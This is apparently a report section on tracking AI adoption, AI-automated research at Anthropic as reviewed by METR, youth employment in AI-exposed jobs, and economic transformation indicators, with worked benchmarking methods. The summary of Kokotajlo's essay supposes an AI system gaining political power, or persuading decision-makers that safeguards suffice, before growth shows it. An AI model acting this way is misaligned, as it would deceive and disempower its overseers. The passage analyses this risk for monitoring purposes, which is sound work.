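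Anthropic's share of token spending rose from 51.3% to 60.5% in the same four weeks. Spending is so concentrated that a few large customers could cause a change of this size by switching suppliers.

The definition of price needs checking. Ramp's table shows OpenAI's price falling by 42%, but OpenAI's shares of spending and volume imply a fall of about 32%. The price figures may come from a different subset of the records than the shares.

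Routing services let customers send requests to many developers' models through a single account, so their data is useful for seeing how quickly customers switch to a new model. But people who like to compare models are more likely to use a router, while a large company may buy directly from a developer. If a large company stopped using a router to get a discount elsewhere, the router's volume would fall without any fall in AI use.

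A tracker should record tokens, spending and average price together, for the same customers wherever possible. Token volume is a reasonable monthly signal of demand for computing but a poor measure of adoption.

### AI doing AI research

Developers are also the only source of data on how far AI has automated their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes measuring how much research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

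Anthropic's own models did the rating and may have given Claude too much credit, but the low February figure suggests that any such error was small that month. If the rating model had wrongly credited Claude with 5% of the work that people led, the February figure would have been at least about 5%. A constant tendency to overcount therefore cannot explain the rise, provided that Anthropic used the same rater and definitions in both months. The rise could still be exaggerated if the rater changed, or if Claude now writes more of the records that the rater reads.

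People could check the estimate by rating a random sample of the same work. With a sample of 500 items and an estimate of 26%, the standard error would be about two percentage points. They would also need to know how Anthropic counts a piece of work, since a thousand small experiments might outweigh one important decision. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to verify such figures.

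Other measures of the speed-up give very different results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to gentic.news, the median answer in a March poll of 130 research staff was that Claude Mythos Preview had raised their output about fourfold. Neither figure measures how much faster the models were improving, because more code or experiments need not produce better models at the same rate.

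### METR's checks

In May 2026 METR criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, which Anthropic had used in its February 2026 Risk Report as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR said that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

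METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the Risk Report relied heavily on material the public could not see, including the survey, internal tests and internal monitoring. The survey might have been adequate for deciding which tools staff liked, but a single miscounted answer mattered when the survey was used as evidence about catastrophic risk.

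METR did a more thorough check in the autumn. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to it for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free tokens.

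METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
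| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The second row matters more than the interval in the first row, because a different choice of analysis could remove nearly all of the acceleration. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

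METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. The pace has doubled, so without AI's contribution Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, though factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025.

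Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published assessment. According to METR, the company explained its extensive redactions by saying the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central question.

The number also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy has a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" it.

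In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of this statement, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

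This indicator is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic should have published the estimate and its range, because readers would have learned more from those than from whether the estimate was above or below 2.

### Metrics that do not depend on one estimate

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes following several measures at once, because each has different weaknesses. If AI makes more high-stakes decisions while people find more defects in its work, that is more worrying than either trend alone. The paper also suggests dividing the tracking according to who has the records.

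| Who | What they could track |
|---|---|
| Companies | Tests of AI research skills, staff surveys, how researchers spend their time, what AI agents have permission to do |
| Governments | Confidential reports on AI use in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI subverts control, how companies use their computing power, and the capital share of research spending |
| Outside organisations | Public estimates of computing use and research headcount, survey designs and time-tracking tools |

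Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up other research. A single figure for the whole company's speed-up would not show the difference.

The capital share is the proportion of research spending that goes on capital such as computing rather than on staff. It should rise as AI replaces researchers' labour, and accountants can calculate it without surveying staff about their productivity. But prices also affect it. If a company spends $60 million on computing and $40 million on staff, the share is 60%. A 20% rise in the price of computing would raise it to 64% with no further automation. Data on headcount and computing use, measured in physical units, would help to distinguish automation from price changes.

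### What to ask for in a data agreement

A tracker that uses private records needs a written agreement with the data provider that first defines the terms. For a payments panel, the definitions should cover which sellers count as AI companies, how annual contracts enter the monthly figures and the cutoffs between firm sizes. For chat logs, they should include the exact questions used to sort the chats and the version of the model that sorts them. The provider should also report how many customers each figure covers and how many joined or left.

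The next term is notice of changes in method. It would be reasonable to request sixty days' warning and three months of figures under both the old and new methods. That overlap would have shown how much of the jump in Ramp's OpenAI figure came from the new method, without anyone having to work backwards from the following month.

Companies should publish past data both as it first appeared and with the whole history recalculated under the new method. Recalculating may be impossible for chat logs if the developer has deleted old conversations to protect privacy. It should then run the new sorting method on the last period it still holds before deleting anything more.

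The agreement should let an independent auditor check a random sample of records and publish whether they support the reported figure. METR's terms with Anthropic are a useful minimum. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The provider should have no right to block publication because it dislikes the result.

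Finally, access can end because a company changes owners, drops a product or loses interest. The tracker's owner should ask for 90 days' notice, a final dated copy of the aggregated data and permission to keep publishing figures already derived from the data. It also helps to run a second source alongside the first for at least a few months, since nobody can arrange an overlap after the first source ends. If a provider refuses these terms, its figures should be used only as a monthly signal.

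## Measuring effects on jobs, output and prices

Payment records show within weeks that a firm has bought AI, but any effect on jobs or output may take years to appear in official statistics. The firm still has to decide which tasks to give the AI, retrain staff and reorganise their work. If it then needs fewer people, it may simply stop replacing those who leave.

Normal variation can hide a modest effect in national statistics for years after it begins. Suppose AI adds half a percentage point to annual productivity growth, which has a standard deviation of about one point. If the years are independent, average growth over n years has a standard error of 1/√n points. The extra half point is detectable at the 95% confidence level once 1.96/√n falls below 0.5, which takes about 15 years. An extra two points would be detectable after one year.

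It is also hard to tell which changes AI caused. AI spread while interest rates were high and the post-pandemic hiring boom was ending, so a fall in hiring has several possible causes. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't only partly solves this, because well-run firms may adopt AI early and would have grown faster anyway. Firms may also change their hiring plans before they deploy any AI tools, as Revelio Labs' monthly *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) notes.

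### What the official statistics offer

The table lists the main American series and how each one usually changes after publication.

| Cadence | Series | Usual revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Jobs by industry, from a survey of employers | In each of the next two months, then yearly against tax records |
| Monthly | Employment by age and occupation, from the Current Population Survey (CPS) of households | Seasonal adjustment each year; new population estimates can shift the level |
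| Monthly | Consumer prices | Seasonal adjustment only |
| Quarterly | Gross domestic product (GDP) | Two more estimates, about a month apart, then yearly updates |
| Quarterly | Labour productivity (output per hour) | Whenever output or hours are revised |
| Quarterly | A near-complete count of jobs from tax records, about five months late | With later quarters |
| Annual | Stocks of equipment and software | Yearly, often several years back |
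| Annual | American Community Survey (ACS) of households | New population estimates can make two years' totals hard to compare |

Some labour-market data come out weekly, including unemployment insurance claims and an ADP employment series. Berger (2026) follows both in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*. But none of these series records whether AI caused a change. The CPS comes closest to being a useful monthly source because it covers both age and occupation, but it samples few young people in any one occupation.

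### Payroll records and the Canaries Dashboard

The Canaries Dashboard, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP Research, uses records from the payroll company ADP to track monthly employment in occupations with different levels of AI exposure. Exposure means how much of a job's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) lists mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders among the most exposed.

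The exposure scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2024 study by Eloundou and colleagues in which GPT-4 rated the tasks in O\*NET. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time needed to do it without lowering quality, 0.5 if the model would need extra software built around it to do so, and 0 otherwise. A job with ten equally important tasks, four scoring 1 and two scoring 0.5, has an exposure of 0.5.

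The lab ranks more than 730 occupations by exposure and divides them into five groups with equal numbers of occupations but very different numbers of workers. In November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the most exposed group accounted for 38.3% of employment in the sample and the least exposed for 6.4%.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the study behind the dashboard, found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed group and 6% in the sample as a whole. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

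The gap comes from reduced hiring. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, whether or not those jobs were exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the Anthropic Economic Index to separate occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Youth employment fell in the first group but showed no similar decline in the second.

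By the study's simpler measure, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later. That is about the same monthly pace as before, so there is no sign that AI's rapid gains in 2026 made the gap grow faster. Earlier versions of the study reported a gap of 13% with data to July 2025, but that figure came from a regression that adjusted for events at each firm, so it can't be compared directly with the 19%.

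The monthly headlines are less informative. ADP Research reported that employment in exposed occupations fell in June 2026 and rose in July. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* puts the July rise at 0.1% over the year. A change that small is not a turning point. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower than a year earlier, the 34th month in a row with a yearly fall.

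The October update suggests that part of the recent weakness has little to do with exposure. The table shows annual changes in employment among workers aged 22 to 25.

| Group | Average year since November 2022 | Past year |
|---|---|---|
| Women, most exposed jobs | −4.5% | −5.4% |
| Women, least exposed jobs | +1.3% | −3.6% |
| Men, most exposed jobs | −2.5% | −3.1% |
| Men, least exposed jobs | +2.7% | +1.1% |

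Among young women, the difference in growth between the most and least exposed jobs shrank from 5.8 points to 1.8, mainly because the least exposed jobs also began to decline. This could reflect a general slowdown in hiring young people. It could also be noise. If the least exposed group's age mix matches the rest of the sample, it has only about 20,000 workers of this age, so a few large employers could change its growth rate.

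### Whom the payroll sample leaves out

The dashboard follows about 25,000 firms that have used ADP continuously for five years. This prevents new ADP customers from changing the results, but it leaves out start-ups and firms that closed. If young programmers moved from large companies to new small ones, the dashboard would show a fall in employment even though they still had jobs. The sample also has too many large firms and manufacturers, and too few shops and restaurants.

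The five-year window moves forward each month, so the set of firms changes a little and past figures can change too. A tracker should save every version of the data. By the end of 2027 the window will no longer include November 2022, so the lab will need a longer window or a new starting point.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the ACS, which covers the whole country. The table shows how much employment growth among the youngest workers in the most exposed group differed from growth in the least exposed group between 2022 and 2024.

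| Industry | ADP sample | ACS (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 points | −2.2 points (−5.5 to +1.1) |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points (−35.3 to −7.2) |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points (+10.4 to +38.6) |

The two sources give very similar results for the white-collar industries where people would most expect AI to matter, but the national survey shows little or no gap overall. Some of the difference may come from new population estimates that changed the ACS weights in 2024. Without weights, the overall ACS gap is −4.7 points, still far smaller than ADP's. The 19% figure is therefore not a good estimate for all young Americans in exposed jobs.

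### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in some other respect. This table covers November 2022 to June 2026 and includes firms that have been in the ADP data since 2018.

| What the comparison holds constant | Gap between most and least exposed, ages 22–25 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
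| Nothing | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

**Interest rates.** Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap. American rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, but the jobs most sensitive to rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure. The sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

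Youth employment in occupations exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall could be a return to normal after over-hiring during the pandemic. The other 17 are harder to explain this way, because the correction should have stopped when employment returned to its old relative level in late 2022. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations also makes little difference to the result.

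Adjusting for education halves the gap, but the interpretation is unclear. The adjustment removes a separate cause if the pandemic damaged recent graduates' skills, but it removes part of AI's effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university.

Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explained the decline in junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method with ADP data and still found a link with AI exposure. The results therefore seem to depend as much on the data used as on the explanation tested.

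With all three adjustments, the gap is less than one and a half standard errors from zero. The timing is also evidence against attributing the whole decline to AI. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a February 2026 update found that with the broadest controls the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier falls probably had other causes. AI remains a plausible cause of part of the gap, but the dashboard measures only a correlation.

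### Why Yale's tracker shows stability

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, has tracked the same labour market with more reassuring results. One of its main measures is a dissimilarity index, which the commentator Friedman explains it builds from CPS data. Such an index compares the mix of occupations at two dates:

D = ½ × Σ|s₁ − s₀|

Here s₀ and s₁ are an occupation's shares of employment at the first and second dates, and Σ means the sum over all occupations. Suppose three occupations have 50%, 30% and 20% of workers at the first date and 47%, 30% and 23% at the second. Ignoring signs, the changes add up to six percentage points, and D is half of that, or 3%. This is the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix.

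Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* reports that in October 2025 the Yale researchers found the mix of jobs changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this had begun before AI was common at work. They also found no clear relationship between AI exposure and employment. A later Yale report, which Fortune (2026) quoted in February, described the overall picture as stability. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* describes similar results.

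The two trackers mostly measure different things. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the ADP sample in November 2022, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. A 19% shortfall among that 57% equals only 0.8% of total employment (0.074 × 0.57 × 0.19). Even if all the missing workers had moved to other occupations, this would account for less than one point on Yale's index. Both trackers also show little effect on employment as a whole.

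Neither index can detect changes within an occupation. A programmer who spends the day checking code that AI wrote still counts as one programmer in the statistics. Friedman makes a similar criticism of the Yale study, arguing that the tools cannot detect how work has changed.

The remaining disagreement is about how many young people across the country have been affected. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the CPS and found no unusual rise in graduate unemployment in summer 2026, even when they included people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that employment just after graduation fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13% for graduates in the most exposed subjects.

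These results can be compatible. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop counts as employed, so the unemployment rate does not rise. The working paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to moves into lower-paying sectors. The payroll study found little change in base pay linked to exposure, but comparing pay within jobs would miss a graduate's move to a worse-paid job. A tracker should therefore follow new graduates' earnings as well as their unemployment rate.

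### Tracking a transformation of the whole economy

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's other tracker began in June 2026 as the Takeoff Tracker and by July was called the Transformation Tracker. It is meant to show whether AI is causing a much larger economic change, at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. In one such scenario, machines replace labour so completely that the economy can grow simply by building more machines.

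The tracker builds on Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), which proposed tests for whether computing was about to cause runaway growth and concluded that it was not. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) lists six tests and explains which ones it uses.

| Nordhaus's test | Used? | Reason for dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | No | Timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret |
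| Productivity growth rises | Yes | – |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes | – |
| Capital grows faster than output | No | AI could push the ratio either way |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Yes | – |
| Productivity gains outside the official accounts rise | No | No regular estimates yet |

Companies may build data centres years before the centres raise output much, which would increase the ratio of capital to output. Once machines could run production largely by themselves, each unit of capital might produce more, and the ratio would fall. People tracking the ratio therefore could not tell whether to treat a rise or a fall as a warning.

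Dropping the first test is a greater loss, because Nordhaus thought the key question was how easily information can replace other inputs, such as labour. Capital's rising share of income is only indirect evidence on that question, since the share could also rise if large firms gained more power to set prices.

### How the tracker grades an indicator

The lab added other measures, for a total of 12. It grades each one by how unusual its recent values would be if it had stayed around its 2010 level.

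1. **Put the data on a suitable scale.** The lab arranges every indicator so that a rise points towards transformation. It converts each share s to ln(s/(1 − s)), because a share cannot go below 0% or above 100% and the converted value has no such limits.
2. **Fit a straight line to the years before 2020.** The data usually start in 1997. The model is y = a + bt + u, where t is time and u is the distance from the line. Each value of u depends partly on earlier ones, because a strong year often follows another strong year. Ignoring this autocorrelation would make ordinary runs of high values look too unusual.
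3. **Allow for errors in the line.** A computer uses the fitted model to generate many artificial histories, then fits a new line to each. The differences between these lines show how uncertain the original one is.
4. **Simulate the years after 2019.** For each artificial history, the computer generates later values that vary around the new line's 2010 value. The trend itself stops in 2010.
5. **Compare yearly averages.** The lab averages the latest year of real data and compares it with one-year averages of the simulated values.
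6. **Assign a grade.** At or above the 95th percentile of the simulations, the evidence is "strong". From the 80th percentile up to the 95th it is "mild", and at or below the 20th it is "contradictory". Everything else is "neutral".

The lab chose 2010 for two reasons. If an indicator had been falling before 2020, extending its trend line would give even lower values, so levelling off would look like evidence of transformation. Using the 2010 value means the indicator has to recover first. The lab also wanted a long-running rise to count as evidence if it continued, or if the indicator kept its gains from 2010 to 2019.

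The second choice makes "strong" easy to misread. Suppose an indicator starts at 30 in 2010 and rises by 0.3 a year, and its simulated yearly averages have a standard deviation of 2. Their 95th percentile is 33.3. If the conversion in step 1 is left out, the indicator reaches that level in 2021, before ChatGPT existed and without any acceleration.

That is reasonable for studying a long shift from labour to capital, which may have started well before modern AI. To detect something new, analysts could add a stricter test that requires an indicator to exceed both its simulated range around 2010 and a similar range around the extended trend. The indicator in the example would fail this test. But the stricter test would also miss automation that was already driving a steady rise.

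### The June and July readings

The table compares the version updated on 1 July with the June 2026 version, for which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab used the old name.

| Indicator | June 2026 | 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | Neutral | Neutral |
| Growth in total factor productivity (output not explained by more labour or capital) | Neutral | Neutral |
| Growth in labour productivity | Neutral | Neutral |
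| Ten-year real interest rate | Neutral | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Strong |
| Capital's share of the price of electronics, including its suppliers | Neutral | Neutral |
| Highest such share in any industry | Neutral | Neutral |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research capital | Mild | Mild |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong | Strong |
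| Growth in energy use | Neutral | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Mild |

The number of strong grades stayed at two, while mild grades rose from three to four and neutral grades fell from seven to six. The lab describes both strong indicators as continuing long-running upward trends, so neither is evidence of a recent change of pace. With 12 indicators, some positive grades should also appear by chance. In a later overview, the lab still found no decisive evidence of transformation.

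The only grade that changed was for real interest rates, which investors set in markets every working day. Three of the other indicators use stocks of equipment, software and research that the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates once a year. Those figures usually appear in the autumn of the following year, so the newest can be about 21 months old just before the next release. Updating the dashboard every month cannot make them newer. A tracker should show the period each input covers next to its grade.

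For indicators with monthly data, the one-year average in step 5 makes the grades less erratic but adds a further delay. If growth in electricity generation suddenly rose by six points and stayed there, the average would rise by only half a point after one month and three points after six months.

### Gains that output statistics miss

GDP measures output largely by what people pay, so a free chatbot may add almost nothing to it even if it saves users hours of work. Statisticians can also mismeasure real output, which they calculate by dividing spending by a price index, if the index misses price cuts. Suppose AI helps lawyers halve the price of a standard contract and they sell as many as before. Real output is unchanged, but if the index misses the price cut, the statistics will show output halving because spending has halved.

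The lab's GDP-B project tries to measure benefits to consumers directly. It asks people for their willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which they would give up a product for a set time. If someone uses generative AI for free and would need at least $40 to give it up for a month, it is worth about $40 a month to them. If they pay for it, part of that value goes to the provider, and the rest is consumer surplus, the value a product has for its users beyond what they pay.

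The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that total consumer surplus from generative AI grew between July 2025 and March 2026, mostly because individual users valued it more. Between March and July 2026 their average valuation fell slightly, so growth in that period had to come from more people using it.

The average value people place on AI can fall even if nobody values it less than before, because newcomers may value it less than existing users do. If 100 people value it at $50 each and 50 newcomers value it at $20 each, the average falls from $50 to $40, but the total rises from $5,000 to $6,000. To tell whether existing users have come to value AI less, researchers need to ask some of the same people again.

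The dollar amounts are less reliable than the direction of change. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and their answers to hypothetical questions may not match their real choices. People also can't pay rent or taxes with consumer surplus, so a large gain does not compensate someone who loses a job. With readings at only three dates so far, this measure works best as an annual baseline beside GDP.

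### Whether GDP can warn of transformative AI

Some researchers define the arrival of transformative AI by economic growth. Under one common definition, a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes more than 23 years, so such a change would be unmistakable once it began.

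Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that GDP growth could speed up too late to serve as a warning. The event that matters for safety is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but possibly through different abilities and after different delays. Anyone who uses GDP as a warning therefore needs a reason to expect growth to speed up first.

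Kokotajlo gives several reasons it might not. Speeding up the world economy requires factories, new products and AI that costs less than human workers, but gaining political power might require only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Instead of seizing power openly, an AI system could persuade decision-makers that existing safeguards were adequate. Governments might also keep their best AI for military use, which would slow its effect on ordinary business.

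The essay uses European colonisation as a historical comparison. By 1700, European powers controlled the oceans and most of the Americas, but growth in the world economy took off only around 1850. Someone watching only output would have missed a change that was already hard to reverse. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy, and accepts that the point of no return could also come at the same time as faster growth or years after it, so the argument shows only that GDP is an unreliable warning.

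The Stanford Digital Economy Lab chose direct economic measures over what it calls "more leading, speculative indicators" because a transformation of growth and productivity should eventually appear in the economic measures. That choice makes sense for establishing whether AI has transformed the economy, which high benchmark scores cannot show because firms may be unable to use the models profitably. But neutral grades on the economic measures provide little reassurance about dangerous capabilities, which evaluators have to test for directly.

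Real interest rates are a partial exception, because they can rise before growth does. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. The indicator works only if investors see the change coming and expect to benefit from it. Government borrowing and central bank policy also affect rates, so the move from neutral to mild in July is weak evidence that investors expect an AI boom.

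## Tying fast series to slow ones

When a fast series and a slow one measure different things, such as interest rates and yearly equipment stocks, a tracker can only show them side by side. When they measure the same thing, an analyst can combine them by adjusting the fast series to agree with the slower, more reliable one, which is called anchoring. The combined series has the level of the slow series and the within-year movements of the fast one.

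Statistical offices routinely anchor quarterly GDP figures to annual ones, because their annual data are more complete. National accountants call this benchmarking. *Benchmarking and Reconciliation*, a chapter of the IMF's 2017 manual for national accountants, explains the standard methods.

Tying a fast series to a slow one makes sense only if the slow one is reliable. The IMF warns against adjusting good quarterly data to fit worse annual data. This is a real risk with AI, where some yearly figures are republished old benchmark scores. Anchoring is unnecessary if the yearly figure is just an average of the fast series. If a tracker takes its annual figure for AI adoption by American businesses from the fortnightly Census survey, for example, the two series already agree.

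### A worked example

Suppose a quarterly indicator of AI adoption, such as the share of a payment company's customers that buy AI, is 40%, 44%, 48% and 52% in one year and 54%, 58%, 62% and 66% in the next. A large annual survey finds that adoption among all firms averaged 20% in the first year and 30% in the second.

The simplest correction multiplies all the quarterly values in a year by the same number. The indicator averages 46 in the first year, so the multiplier is 20/46, or 0.435. In the second year it averages 60, so the multiplier is 30/60, or 0.5. The quarterly estimates now average to the correct annual figures, but estimated adoption rises 19% between the last quarter of the first year and the next quarter, from 22.6% to 27.0%, while the indicator rises only 4%.

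National accountants call this the step problem. It arises because the multiplier changes all at once at the start of each year, and it can reverse the direction of a series. In one of the IMF's examples, the indicator rises by 1.1% at the turn of the year, but simple scaling turns this into a fall of 0.7%.

Denton's proportional method spreads the correction over all the quarters. Let iₜ be the indicator in quarter t and xₜ the estimate of adoption. The method chooses the eight estimates that

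minimise Σ (xₜ/iₜ − xₜ₋₁/iₜ₋₁)², summed over t = 2 to 8,

subject to (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/4 = 20 and (x₅ + x₆ + x₇ + x₈)/4 = 30.

The ratio xₜ/iₜ is the multiplier. Squaring its changes penalizes one large change more than several small ones that add up to the same amount, so the ratio rises gradually.

| Quarter | Indicator | Simple scaling | Denton | Denton's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, Q1 | 40 | 17.4% | 16.8% | 0.420 |
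| Year 1, Q2 | 44 | 19.1% | 18.7% | 0.425 |
| Year 1, Q3 | 48 | 20.9% | 20.9% | 0.436 |
| Year 1, Q4 | 52 | 22.6% | 23.6% | 0.453 |
| Year 2, Q1 | 54 | 27.0% | 25.8% | 0.477 |
| Year 2, Q2 | 58 | 29.0% | 28.7% | 0.496 |
| Year 2, Q3 | 62 | 31.0% | 31.5% | 0.508 |
| Year 2, Q4 | 66 | 33.0% | 34.0% | 0.515 |

The first four Denton estimates add up to 80.0, an average of 20%, and the last four add up to 120.0, an average of 30%. The sum of squared changes in the ratio is 0.0016, compared with 0.0043 for simple scaling.

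Adoption still rises by 9% at the turn of the year, more than the indicator does. It has to outgrow the indicator at some point, because the survey average grew by 50% between the two years and the indicator average by only 30%. Denton's method spreads the extra growth across every quarter instead of putting it all into one.

The calculation is a set of linear equations that free software can solve. The IMF offers an Excel add-in called XLPBM, and the National Bank of Belgium and Eurostat offer JDemetra+. When an adoption rate is close to 100%, anchoring the share of firms that do not use AI is safer, because a multiplier applied to the share that do could push the estimate above 100%.

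If each industry is anchored separately, the industry figures will no longer average to the national figure. The IMF's practical solution is to anchor each series first, then divide the remaining discrepancy among them in proportion to their size, one year at a time.

### Estimating the current quarter

Most readers care more about the present than about the past two years, and the next annual survey may be many months away. If the indicator is 68 in the first quarter of the third year, the estimate depends on what happens to the ratio.

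Denton's method carries the last quarterly ratio forward, which gives 0.515 × 68, or 35.0%. Simple scaling carries forward the last annual ratio of 0.5 and gives 34.0%. The related Cholette-Dagum method moves the ratio gradually back towards its average over the whole period, here 0.472. At the speed the IMF recommends, half of the gap between the ratio and its average closes within a year, and the estimate is 34.4%.

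Denton's answer is the best of the three if the survey is steadily pulling away from the indicator, but the Cholette–Dagum answer is better if the ratio was temporarily high. Two annual readings are too few to tell which is happening, so the IMF recommends at least five years of data for estimating the present, though it accepts two for anchoring the past.

For American businesses, the Census adoption rate of 24.6% in early October 2026 was about 0.44 times the 55.9% that Ramp reported for September. Multiplying Ramp's next monthly figure by 0.44 would give a sound national estimate only if the ratio is stable, which a single comparison can't show. The ratio will change if Ramp's mix of customers does.

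### Regression and factor methods

Economists call an estimate of the present a nowcast. *A survey of econometric methods for mixed-frequency data* (Foroni and Marcellino, 2013) reviews the main families of models used to produce nowcasts. These models use past data to estimate the relationship between fast and slow series, whereas Denton's method only smooths a ratio.

Methods for tying fast series to slow ones have to cope with what forecasters call the ragged edge. On any given day, one series may run to last week, another to last month and a third to the previous quarter. According to *Nowcasting using regression on signatures* (2023), a common solution is the bridge equation, in which the forecaster first predicts the missing months of each fast series and then relates the completed series to the slow one. Errors in the predicted months carry over into the second step.

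**Chow and Lin's regression.** This method assumes that the unknown quarterly value is a straight-line function of the indicator plus an error that fades slowly:

xₜ = a + b·iₜ + uₜ, where uₜ = ρuₜ₋₁ + a new random shock.

The analyst estimates a, b and ρ from annual averages, then distributes each year's leftover error smoothly over its quarters. If the indicator runs past the last annual survey, the analyst uses the same equation to estimate the later quarters. If several indicators end on different dates, the analyst has to fill in the missing values first. The IMF advises using only one indicator, and checking that b is positive and clearly different from zero and that ρ is close to one.

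The invented example shows why this takes a long history. With annual averages of 20 and 30, and indicator averages of 46 and 60, b must be 10/14, or 0.71, and a must be −12.9. The fit is perfect because any two points lie on a straight line, and there is no third point to test it against. The resulting estimates, from 15.7% to 34.3%, look plausible, but the equation also implies that adoption is zero when the indicator is 18. Ten annual readings would be a sensible minimum, since the IMF sets that number for fitting even a simple forecasting model to the annual ratios.

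**Mixed-frequency regression (MIDAS).** The name is short for mixed-data sampling. Here the slow series is the thing to predict, and the fast readings enter the equation directly. An ordinary regression of a quarterly figure on 13 weekly readings would need 13 separate coefficients and a constant. MIDAS assumes instead that the weights on the weeks follow a smooth curve:

wⱼ = exp(θ₁j + θ₂j²) / Σₖ exp(θ₁k + θ₂k²)

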